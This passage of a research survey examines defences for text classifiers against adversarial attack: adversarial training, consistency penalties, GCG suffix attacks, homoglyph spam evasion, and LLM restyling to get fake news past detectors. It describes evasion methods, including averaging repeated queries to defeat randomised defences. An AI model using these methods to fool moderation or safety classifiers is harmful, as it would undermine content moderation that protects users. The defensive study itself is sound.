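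Papers in this area often use "robustness" for something other than resistance to attack. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) describes a program that generates extra hateful text for training classifiers. It uses neutral sentences from a language model to keep the generated text from drifting in meaning. On four hate-speech benchmarks, it gave the best average F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. That is useful to a moderator with few examples, but a higher F1 does not imply higher accuracy under attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues' sentiment classifiers improved on ordinary tests but became much less accurate under attack.

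By contrast, *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) measured accuracy under attack and reported large gains on one dataset, but its extra training examples were attacked texts.

The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (2025) also lists lost context, drift in meaning and redundancy among the faults of machine-written variations. Redundant text adds quantity without diversity, which was also the weakness of the workers' edits. Drift in meaning is worse for a defence because it trains the model to ignore real differences, which PACT's screening was meant to prevent. The survey recommends filtering the text with entailment models and similarity measures.

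### Broad pretraining

Pretraining supplies far more variety than any of these methods, and it happens before anyone has a particular task or attack in mind. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how well it prepares a model for unfamiliar data by training classifiers on one kind of text and testing them on another, such as short reviews by critics and long ones by ordinary viewers, or reviews of different kinds of restaurant.

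Pretrained models lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar text than older ones. BERT, trained to recognise entailment in telephone conversations, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. An LSTM's performance at judging whether two sentences mean similar things fell by more than 35% on unfamiliar text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly.

Larger versions of the same model were no more robust than smaller ones. RoBERTa did better than the large version of BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this partly to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the data's size from that of its diversity, and the two models also differ in training method. Data quantity alone is a poor explanation for the wider gap between old and new models, because the GloVe word vectors in some of the older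 models were trained on about 840 billion tokens, while BERT was trained on about 3 billion.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out attacks because they considered adversarial examples often remote from practical concerns. In later experiments that attacked BERT and RoBERTa, RoBERTa's advantage largely disappeared. Undefended RoBERTa did slightly better than BERT under TextFooler on both sets of short film reviews in Wang and Lin's benchmark, but BERT did better when Raina and colleagues recalibrated both models on one of those sets.

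These comparisons were not designed to test pretraining, and the two models differ in more than their data. Still, the model trained on broader text did not consistently do better, and neither model classified more than about a fifth of the reviews correctly under attack from TextFooler.

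## Training on attacked text, and whether protection carries over to other attacks

Broad pretraining left BERT and RoBERTa easy to fool, so many defenders train on the model's own mistakes. In adversarial training, software attacks the model, adds the altered texts to the training data under their original labels and trains the model again. Unlike rule-based edits or workers' revisions, these examples target known weaknesses. A model trained this way should resist the same attack better, but it is much less certain whether it also resists other attacks.

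### An inner search and an outer update

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, write the goal of training as

$$\min_\theta\ \text{average of}\ \big[L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,L(\theta,A(\theta,x,y),y)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is a text with label $y$, $L$ is the loss, and $A$ is an attack that returns an altered version of $x$. Yoo and Qi set $\alpha$ to 1, so ordinary and attacked texts count equally.

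The inner step searches for a damaging edit while the weights stay fixed, and the outer step then adjusts the weights to classify that same text correctly. Old examples become less useful as the model changes. In the toy scorer, "amazing" stopped working while "superb" still worked. The search therefore has to be repeated as training continues.

Generating attacked text during training takes a lot of computation. When training shifts word vectors, the gradient directly gives a damaging direction, but an attack that changes real words has to search a huge number of altered versions, running the model on each one it tries. Some search methods need tens of thousands of runs for one example. The programs that check whether an edit preserves meaning also use memory that the model needs. Yoo and Qi therefore generate attacked texts before each pass through the data rather than before each weight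 update.

Their attack, A2T (Attacking to Training), saves time in two ways. TextFooler's deletion test takes one run of the model per word. A2T ranks all the words at once by the size of the loss gradient with respect to each word's vector:

$$I(x_i)=\left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}\right\|_1$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of word $x_i$. It then replaces words in order of importance, choosing from each word's 20 nearest neighbours in a set of vectors adjusted to bring out synonyms. The part of speech must stay the same, and at most 10% of the words may change. The other saving comes from checking similarity of meaning with a smaller language model.

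Attacking 1,000 film reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. At those rates, producing the 12,000 attacked reviews that A2T training requires on IMDB would take about 20 hours with A2T and 58 with TextFooler.

### Protection against the training attack and others

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes, Yelp reviews and the SNLI entailment problems. They trained the models for one ordinary pass through the data, then for three passes that included attacked versions of 20% of the training texts. The table gives the success rates of new attacks on BERT before and after A2T training.

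| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T (used in training) | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6% → 61.7% | 37.7% → 33.2% | 47.1% → 42.5% | 77.9% → 76.7% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
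| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

The held-out attacks mostly differ in where they get substitute words. A2T-MLM and BAE use a language model's guesses for a hidden word, while PWWS and PSO use databases of word meanings.

Protection carried over well on IMDB. BERT's accuracy under attack, calculated from these attack success rates and its clean accuracy, rose from 54% to about 82% for A2T and from 14% to about 32% for TextFooler. But on Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI, the success rates of three of the five held-out attacks fell by less than two percentage points, and on Yelp, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often than before.

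The TextFooler results are especially discouraging because TextFooler draws its substitutes from the same kind of word vectors as A2T. But its limits are looser, whereas A2T can change at most 10% of the words, or two in a 20-word review. Training on such a restricted attack evidently gives little protection against one that edits more freely, even when the two use similar synonyms.

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained model on 1,000 TextFooler texts that had fooled the undefended model on IMDB. It classified 94% of them correctly, but a new TextFooler search against it still succeeded 66% of the time.

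### The claim of a regularising effect

Yoo and Qi credit A2T with a "regularization effect" because it often improved accuracy on ordinary text. This clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset and fell slightly in the other two, both on SNLI. Accuracy on text from another domain, such as Yelp reviews for a model trained on IMDB, also rose in six of eight cases, but by less than a point, and the largest change was a loss of 2.2 points. On Rotten Tomatoes, which has 1,000 test reviews, the two gains in clean accuracy are a net two and five more reviews classified correctly.

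Yoo and Qi also found that training brought the model's representations of original and attacked texts closer together. A consistency penalty would have a similar effect, so it is reasonable to think that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. But this doesn't explain the higher clean accuracy, and training on A2T-MLM's edits lowered clean accuracy in all eight cases. Yoo and Qi suggest that a language model often proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning. For example, it could replace "good" with "bad" before "film", and training would then use the original label even though it is now wrong.

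An independent comparison, *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022), did not reproduce the benefit. A2T lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.6% on IMDB and from 85.3% to 83.6% on Rotten Tomatoes. It also lowered accuracy on Yelp, by up to 3.4 points. Shifting word vectors with PGD raised accuracy in all four of these tests, but on IMDB it also raised the average success rate of four attacks from 63.8% to 66.2%.

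### Aimed examples against general variety

Both groups compared training on attacked text with augmentation that isn't aimed at the model's weaknesses. Back-translation, for example, rewords a text by translating it into another language and back. SSMBA hides some words and uses a language model to fill the gaps.

Yoo and Qi added about the same number of examples with each method. For BERT on IMDB, A2T training cut the A2T attack's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7%, compared with 33.1% for back-translation and 29.5% for SSMBA. Most of that advantage disappeared against the held-out A2T-MLM attack, which succeeded 61.7% of the time after A2T training, 68.8% after back-translation and 59.6% after SSMBA. SSMBA's narrow lead may arise because it and A2T-MLM both use a language model to fill in hidden words. On the other datasets, general augmentation usually helped only a little and sometimes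 made matters worse.

Altinisik and colleagues got a much better result from back-translation on IMDB:

| Training data for BERT | Average attack success, IMDB | Average attack success, Rotten Tomatoes | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 1.3 hours |
| With A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 26.7 hours |
| With A2T-MLM | 49.2% | 57.2% | 24.9 hours |
| With back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 3.5 hours |

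Altinisik and colleagues attribute the IMDB result to the dataset's long reviews, which make it easier to produce good and varied rewordings. Back-translation beat A2T training even under the A2T attack, 36.4% to 51.1%, the opposite of what Yoo and Qi found. Altinisik and colleagues used a smaller BERT, but the cause of the disagreement is unclear. On Rotten Tomatoes, the two methods were about equally effective, though back-translation took far less computation. The case for varied training data over adversarial examples therefore depends heavily on one dataset and one set of tests.

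### Attacked text with an explicit penalty

Adding a penalty while keeping the source of attacked texts the same tests regularisation more clearly. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, do this with a method called FLAT, which learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for every word and multiplies the word's vector by that score. When an attack replaces "fantastic" with "marvelous", FLAT penalises the difference between their scores, which pushes the model to give both words similar importance. A further term encourages the model to rely on a few important words.

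Chen and Ji trained BERT on short film reviews attacked by TextFooler and then tested it on six other word-swap attacks. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under those attacks by only 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points over the undefended model. FLAT, with the same number of rounds of attack and retraining, raised it by 2.3 to 6.2 points. For a CNN, FLAT raised accuracy by 5 to 39 points, while ordinary adversarial training made the model easier to fool under four of the six attacks.

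They also removed the parts of FLAT one at a time. Under TextFooler, an undefended LSTM classified 5.1% of reviews correctly. Ordinary adversarial training raised this to 12.4% and FLAT to 17.8%. FLAT's accuracy fell to 10.0% without the penalty on word pairs and to 8.2% without the term that favours a few important words. The extra protection therefore depended on both forms of regularisation, although even the full method misclassified more than 80% of the reviews under attack.

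### Aligning whole groups of texts

Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, apply a penalty to groups of texts rather than to pairs of words. They observed that attacked reviews form separate clusters in a model's internal representation, away from ordinary reviews with the same label. Their method minimises

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{distance}}$$

where the first term is the usual classification loss on unaltered texts and the second measures how far apart the two groups are. The main version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities:

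$$\text{MMD}^2=s_{\text{ordinary}}+s_{\text{attacked}}-2\,s_{\text{between}}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and $s_{\text{between}}$ is the average similarity across them. If the averages are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the result is 1.0. The result falls to zero when texts from different groups are as similar as texts from the same group.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes. Each SemRoDe model trained on texts from a single attack.

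| Training method | Clean | PWWS | BertAttack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler texts added as data | 85.6% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% |
| A2T | 86.8% | 18.0% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| SemRoDe with PWWS | 86.0% | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| SemRoDe with BertAttack | 85.8% | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
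| SemRoDe with TextFooler | 85.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| SemRoDe with TextBugger | 85.8% | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

SemRoDe did equally well on average whether or not it was trained on the attack used in the test. Averaged over the four attacks, it scored 37.9% in both cases, against 18.4% for the undefended model. Adding TextFooler's texts to the training data without the penalty gave BERT no protection.

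The choice of distance measure also mattered a great deal. When training used texts from TextFooler, MMD gave 39.0% accuracy under that attack, while straight-line distance gave 8.0%, worse than no defence. So the gain comes from how training uses the attacked texts, and texts from one attack were enough to protect against the other three.

Those three are similar, however. Formento and colleagues gave all four training attacks the same greedy search, similarity threshold and limit of 50 candidates per word, so the attacks differed mainly in where their substitutes came from. The result is evidence of transfer from one list of substitutes to another, which the synonym-based defences lacked, but not of transfer to a different kind of edit. The attacks also rely on the model's confidence, so it would be worth repeating them on a recalibrated copy of the model, as Raina and colleagues did for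 the temperature defences.

Formento and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty ignores labels, so it could in principle pull attacked negative reviews towards ordinary positive ones. They also generate the attacked texts in advance and do not update them as the model changes. This takes less computation than A2T but leaves out the repeated search for attacks that adversarial training is meant to provide.

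### People as the attackers

Human writers can find weaknesses that no list of substitute words would reveal. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, paid online workers to write statements about ten paragraphs. A RoBERTa model had to decide whether each statement followed from its paragraph. The workers wrote new sentences rather than rewording existing ones, so the experiment is more a test of targeted training data than of adversarial text manipulation.

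The researchers collected data in three ways for 20 rounds, with 550 statements per round. Some workers saw no model. Others saw the predictions of a fixed model and earned a bonus for each valid statement that fooled it. The rest tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data collected so far. A2T alternates between search and update in the same way. Other workers checked the labels.

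For the final test, Wallace and colleagues, with five other researchers, wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without trying to fool a model, then dropped 21 with unclear labels. Training on ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained against the updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. People scored 93.2%. The gain didn't come from having more data, because the ordinary set was larger after checking, with 7,684 statements against 6,911.

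Wallace and colleagues argue that workers have to invent new kinds of statement as the model improves, and that the resulting diversity helps in the long run. They compared the sets after cutting them to equal size:

| Property of the training statements | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement (0–100) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
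| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the statement | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

The updated model's set was the most diverse on both measures, but its statements were also longer, which by itself produces more distinct word sequences. The last row suggests that data written to fool a model also contained fewer false cues, since a model that never sees the paragraph can do well only by using such cues in the statements.

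Statements written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones, but training on them still gave significantly better results, so diversity can't be the whole explanation. Targeting the model's weaknesses seems to have helped in itself, perhaps by removing false cues. Updating the target model improved results further and came with greater diversity, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of that diversity from the effect of the statements' growing difficulty.

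The examples also helped a model other than the one they had fooled. ALBERT, a newer model, scored 85.8% after training on the data collected against the updated RoBERTa, compared with 83.1% after training on ordinary data. But all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy on two outside collections of entailment problems, so the benefit was limited to problems similar to the training data. Nobody tested the trained models against automated attacks.

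### Larger models and attacks in new positions

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether a language model's size affects its robustness to manipulated text. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models into classifiers. The Pythia models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and the Qwen2.5 models had 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two AI conversations.

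The attacks added strings of mostly meaningless words and symbols instead of swapping synonyms. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients to improve a ten-token string one token at a time. BEAST builds a 25-token string without gradients, and a baseline called RandomToken tries random strings. A reader would notice the nonsense, but it doesn't change the meaning of the email or review.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. In a simple word-length comparison task, size made no difference.

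Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts, some attacked and some ordinary. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

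How far the protection carried over depended on what changed:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the text | BEAST at the end | Strong protection at all sizes |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models improved somewhat, large ones little |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, small ones much less |
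| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No reliable protection at any size |

The final row is the clearest sign of narrow learning, although Howe and colleagues ran that compute-heavy test only once per model. Only the position of the attack string had changed, so the models had evidently learned, in part, to discount nonsense near the end of a text. Varying the position during training would be an obvious remedy, but the defender would again have to think of that variation first.

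Attackers can also use more computation in their search. For each size of model tested on spam, doubling the computation used for adversarial training meant the attacker needed more computation to keep a 2% success rate, but less than twice as much. The increase was even smaller when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger models shifted the balance towards defence, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues, though this extrapolates from models of up to about 12 billion parameters.

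### Protection within a family of edits

In *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla text classifiers, training on one attack appeared to lower the success of others. But the comparison includes only adversarially trained models, so it can't show how much they improved over undefended ones.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that stronger training on word swaps consistently improved resistance to several other word-swapping attacks. Neither this training nor shifting word vectors during training reliably helped against content injection, in which an attacker inserts extra text instead of replacing words. A search engine or reward model could therefore become harder to fool with synonyms while remaining vulnerable to an added passage.

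*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) measures how far protection carries over to other attacks in a BERT filter that detects spam text messages. One version of the filter was trained on messages attacked by inserting characters, and a second had full adversarial training. On five held-out attacks of the same class, the first came within 2.3 percentage points of the second. The gap was 4.0 points when the attack reordered the text and 19.8 when it used homoglyphs, characters from other alphabets that look like ordinary letters.

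A homoglyph looks the same to a person as the letter it replaces but has a different character code. Training on text with inserted characters does little to prepare a model for this substitution, even with many more examples. A defender could add homoglyphs to the training data or convert them to ordinary letters before the message reaches the filter, but both defences require knowing about this type of edit.

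## Fake-news and harmful-content detectors trained on restyled text

A language model can rewrite a whole article in a different tone while keeping its claims, whereas swapping characters or inserting strings leaves most of the text unchanged. Such rewriting is a particular problem for fake-news detectors. Fabricated stories are often sensational and genuine reports are often sober, so a detector trained on labelled articles can classify many of them correctly by their tone. It then misclassifies false stories written in a sober tone and true ones written in a sensational tone.

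### Detectors that judge by tone

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how much detectors rely on tone by having the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite test articles. It rewrote fake stories in the style of a mainstream news outlet and genuine ones in the style of a tabloid. The articles came from PolitiFact (political claims), GossipCop (celebrity news) and LUN (reliable news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda). Half of the articles in each dataset are fake. The scores below are F1, averaged over the real and fake classes, before and after the rewriting.

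| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| LLaMA2-13B, not trained for the task | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

All 13 detectors in the study got worse, and on LUN RoBERTa ended up little better than a coin toss.

Much of this fall, though, comes from true stories rewritten to sound like tabloid copy, which someone trying to get false stories past a detector has no need to do. Wu and colleagues built four test sets by pairing two tabloid styles for the genuine stories with two mainstream styles for the fake ones. For RoBERTa on LUN, switching between the mainstream styles moved F1 by only about one point, while switching between the tabloid styles raised it from 52.5 to 68.3. At least half of the 30-point loss therefore came from the restyled genuine stories.

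LLaMA2 had no training on labelled fake news, yet its performance fell the most, so narrow training sets are not the only source of detectors' reliance on style. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports similar falls for language models used as detectors without further training. On LUN, a LLaMA model's accuracy dropped to about 37% on the two more damaging test sets and 59% on the other two. One caveat in the study is that restyled articles may simply be unfamiliar text that would hurt the model on any task. Ruling that out would require testing the model on a second task with the same articles.

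### One verdict for several tones

Wu and colleagues designed SheepDog to make a detector's verdict independent of tone. For each training article, GPT-3.5 writes one copy in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and one in a lurid tone ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). The detector learns to classify the original article, while a consistency penalty pulls its predictions for the copies towards its prediction for the original:

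$$L_{\text{style}}=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{sober}})+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{lurid}}),\qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Here $p$ is the pair of probabilities, "real" and "fake", for the original, and KL measures how far another pair differs from $p$. Suppose the detector assigns both the original and its lurid copy a 90% probability of being fake. If it assigns the sober copy 60%, the penalty is 0.11. If the sober tone lowers the probability to 20%, which changes the classification to "real", the penalty is 0.57.

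SheepDog also trains the detector to identify content-based reasons that an article is fake. GPT-3.5 labels each fake training article with faults from a list of four: no credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, and conflict with reputable sources. The detector learns to predict these faults for the article and both restyled copies, and to predict none for genuine articles.

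The next table gives F1 on the most damaging kind of test set from the first table, with parts of the method removed.

| Version | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog without the copies and the penalty | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| SheepDog without the reasons | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| Full SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |

Nearly all of the protection comes from the restyled copies and the penalty. The reasons add less than a point, but they give a moderator a specific fault to check.

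### Separating the penalty from the varied text

This ablation can't separate the effects of regularisation and data diversity, because the penalty has nothing to compare without the copies. In the version without reasons, the copies affect training only through the penalty.

A rival method called UDA helps to isolate the value of varied tones. It too penalises a detector for treating two versions of a text differently, but it makes the second version by back-translation, which isn't meant to change the tone. Both methods were available on BERT:

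| F1 under restyling | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDA (back-translated copies) | 77.6 | 69.7 | 62.2 |
| SheepDog (restyled copies) | 81.4 | 73.5 | 80.4 |

SheepDog's lead of 4 to 18 points is much larger than what the reasons contributed in the RoBERTa ablation. A consistency penalty evidently works better when the copies vary in the same way as the attack.

Restyled copies can also help without a penalty. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 on the original articles alone, then on the originals and restyled copies as ordinary labelled examples. The copies raised F1 under attack by 7 to 8 points on each dataset. But they also tripled the amount of training text, and the resulting scores, between 42 and 56, were still around what guessing would achieve. Nobody trained RoBERTa on the same labelled copies with and without the penalty, which would show how much the penalty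 itself adds.

Using more tones did not always improve results. When Wu and colleagues used one sober and one lurid tone, the pairs that included "sensational" scored about 86 on LUN, as high as the full set of four, while those with "emotionally triggering" scored about 77. Choosing the right tone mattered more on LUN than having several, probably because "sensational" is closer to the tabloid style of the test articles. On PolitiFact and GossipCop, the full set beat every pair, but by at most two points.

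GPT-3.5 wrote both the training copies and the test articles, so SheepDog might have learned to handle only that model's writing. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for its results, because a version that used LLaMA2 in training did nearly as well on PolitiFact and GossipCop and lost about 4 points on LUN. The tests still relied on fixed style prompts, whereas an adaptive attacker would try many rewrites against SheepDog itself and keep the ones that evaded detection.

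### Choosing styles that confuse the detector

SheepDog uses the same four tones throughout training. *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdStyle, which searches for new styles as the detector changes. In each of ten rounds, a language model is given earlier rewriting instructions, with scores for how well they confused the detector, and generates 30 more. AdStyle tests each new instruction on 30 training articles and keeps three of the instructions. It then rewrites the whole training set with those three and trains the detector on the copies with their original labels. AdStyle has no consistency penalty, so any gain comes from the data.

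The measure of confusion uses AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake article as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The score for an instruction is

$$s_{\text{confusion}}=1-1.8\,|\text{AUC}-0.5|$$

An instruction scores 0.19 if it leaves the detector's AUC at 0.95, and 0.91 if it lowers the AUC to 0.55. An instruction that lowers the AUC to 0.05 also scores 0.19, because AdStyle favours styles that make the detector uncertain over those that reverse its predictions. Park and colleagues worry that a reversal means the rewriting has disrupted the content.

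AdStyle uses a language model to check what share of the rewritten articles keep their meaning. To measure diversity, it gives each instruction a vector, which is the average change the instruction makes to BERT's representation of the articles. It multiplies each vector by the instruction's scores for confusion and meaning, then picks three instructions whose vectors lie far apart. An instruction that distorts the meaning or barely confuses the detector gets a short vector, so it is less likely to be picked.

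In the tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote all the articles, real and fake, in the style of one newspaper at a time. This removes the difference in tone between real and fake articles, whereas Wu and colleagues' test reversed it. The table gives the average AUC over four newspapers.

| Training data | Ordinary | UDA | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.940 |
| PolitiFact, 10% of the data | 0.611 | 0.624 | 0.653 | 0.783 |
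| GossipCop | 0.845 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
| COVID-19 posts | 0.874 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.972 |

AdStyle did best throughout and used no consistency penalty, so a detector can become much more robust to restyling without one. But AdStyle also trained on far more styles than SheepDog, so its better results don't show that the penalty is useless.

Park and colleagues removed parts of AdStyle in tests on PolitiFact. Averaging their results over the four newspapers gives the following figures.

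| Version | Average AUC under restyling |
|---|---|
| No scores from earlier instructions | 0.883 |
| Confusion as the only criterion | 0.925 |
| No confusion criterion | 0.927 |
| Random choice among the proposals | 0.930 |
| No meaning criterion | 0.931 |
| Full AdStyle | 0.940 |

The confusion criterion adds 0.013 to the score and the meaning criterion adds 0.009. No version removes only the diversity criterion, but the version that selects for confusion and diversity scores 0.006 higher than the one that selects for confusion alone. These differences are small for a test set of about 155 articles, and Park and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs. Choosing proposals at random worked slightly better than choosing the most confusing ones. Including the scores from earlier rounds made a much larger difference, 0.057, so most of the benefit came from telling the language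 model which styles were already known to be difficult for the detector.

AdStyle's restyled copies made the detector more robust than SheepDog's did, despite their less varied vocabulary (0.503 against 0.634 on a measure of lexical diversity). But the copies were much less predictable to the detector's underlying language model, because AdStyle's search had settled on odd tones such as macabre and chaotic. Park and colleagues attribute the extra robustness to these unfamiliar sentence structures.

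AdStyle kept most of its advantage when another language model, Gemini-Pro, rewrote the test articles. Its AUC was 0.912, against 0.890 for SheepDog and 0.831 for ordinary training. It also scored highest on articles rewritten by a paraphrasing program trained to fool detectors, but Park and colleagues do not describe retraining that program against AdStyle. A later defence, in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), focuses on emotion and trains the detector to give the same verdict when an article's sentiment changes.

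### Is regularisation tied to one kind of attack?

Chai and colleagues claim that regularisation for text usually works against only one kind of attack, and their objection to pulling synonyms together is part of this claim. They also expect aligning predictions for original and attacked texts to help only against attacks like those in the training data. Their tests partly contradict this. They attacked BERT on PHEME, a collection of tweets labelled as rumours or not, and repeated each test 20 times.

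| Attack success (%) | Typos | Word swaps | Rephrasing | Mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| FTML (synonyms pulled together) | 43.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 | 64.5 |
| OutReg (predictions aligned) | 44.5 | 42.0 | 37.6 | 56.5 |
| FIM (sensitivity penalised) | 56.5 | 59.1 | 52.3 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |

FTML lowered the success of typo attacks by 13 points, almost as much as it did for word swaps. If the argument were right, it should have done nothing against typos. It did fail against rephrasing. OutReg, a consistency penalty modelled on ASCC's, reduced the success of all four attacks, each by more than adversarial training did. FIM, which penalises the directions in which the model is most sensitive, barely helped and made rephrasing attacks more effective. This fits the earlier evidence that gradient penalties are poorly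 suited to text.

OutReg showed less of an advantage in a stricter test. Chai and colleagues trained it on typos, word swaps and rephrasing, held out the mixed attack, and gave all the defences five models and several versions of each input. The mixed attack succeeded 17.5% of the time against OutReg, the same as against a defence trained only on random synonyms. Accuracy under attack was 79.9% for OutReg and 77.3% for the other defence. The claim of narrowness is therefore too strong for typos and word swaps, but these results don't establish broad protection.

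### Rewording the text at the moment of judgement

Chai and colleagues propose a framework, LLM-SGA, that applies varied text after training. It uses the language model LLaMA to reword each incoming post several times, then averages the harm scores of the original and the rewordings. If a manipulated post scores 0.3 and its four rewordings score 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.7 and the system flags the post.

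They give a lower limit on the probability of a correct verdict:

$$P(\text{correct})\ge 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

$N$ is the number of rewordings, $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores, and $\delta$ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. With $\sigma=0.3$ and $\delta=0.2$, the limit rises from 55% for four rewordings to 77.5% for nine. The calculation assumes that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold and that the errors on different rewordings are unrelated. Neither assumption is safe for a detector that relies on tone. If someone retells a false story in a sober tone, LLaMA's rewordings may all be sober too, and averaging their scores would repeat the mistake.

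On a single BERT, LLM-SGA cut the success rates of the four attacks in the table to between 16% and 32%. A simpler defence, in which a language model cleans up the text once without averaging, cut them to between 19% and 35%, so averaging adds only a little. Using five different detectors lowered the rates to between 12% and 20%.

The full system, ARHOCD, adds adversarial training and gives less weight to detectors and rewordings whose scores vary widely. The held-out mixed attack succeeded against it 13.2% of the time. That rate rose to 14.8% when fixed weights replaced the learned ones, and to 30.7% when BERT was the only detector, so most of the protection comes from combining different models.

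These rates may overstate the protection. Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know how the detector works, but a system that rewords its input differently each time gives noisy feedback to an attacker searching for text that evades it. That noise can stall the search without making the system harder to fool, much as extreme model confidence did in Raina and colleagues' experiments. An adaptive attacker could submit each candidate text several times and average the outputs.

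### What a detector loses by ignoring style

Style can be evidence that a story is fake. Suppose 70% of fake stories and 30% of genuine ones are sensational. If a detector judges from content alone that a story is 50% likely to be fake, a sensational tone raises that probability to 70% and a sober tone lowers it to 30%. If half of the sensational fakes switch to a sober tone, the probabilities become 54% and 48%, so tone is barely useful. A detector that ignores style therefore loses useful evidence when few people disguise their stories, but very little when many do.

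Style may also be weaker evidence of falsehood than it seems. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which stylistic features distinguished fiercely partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but fake news from real news with an F1 of only 0.46.

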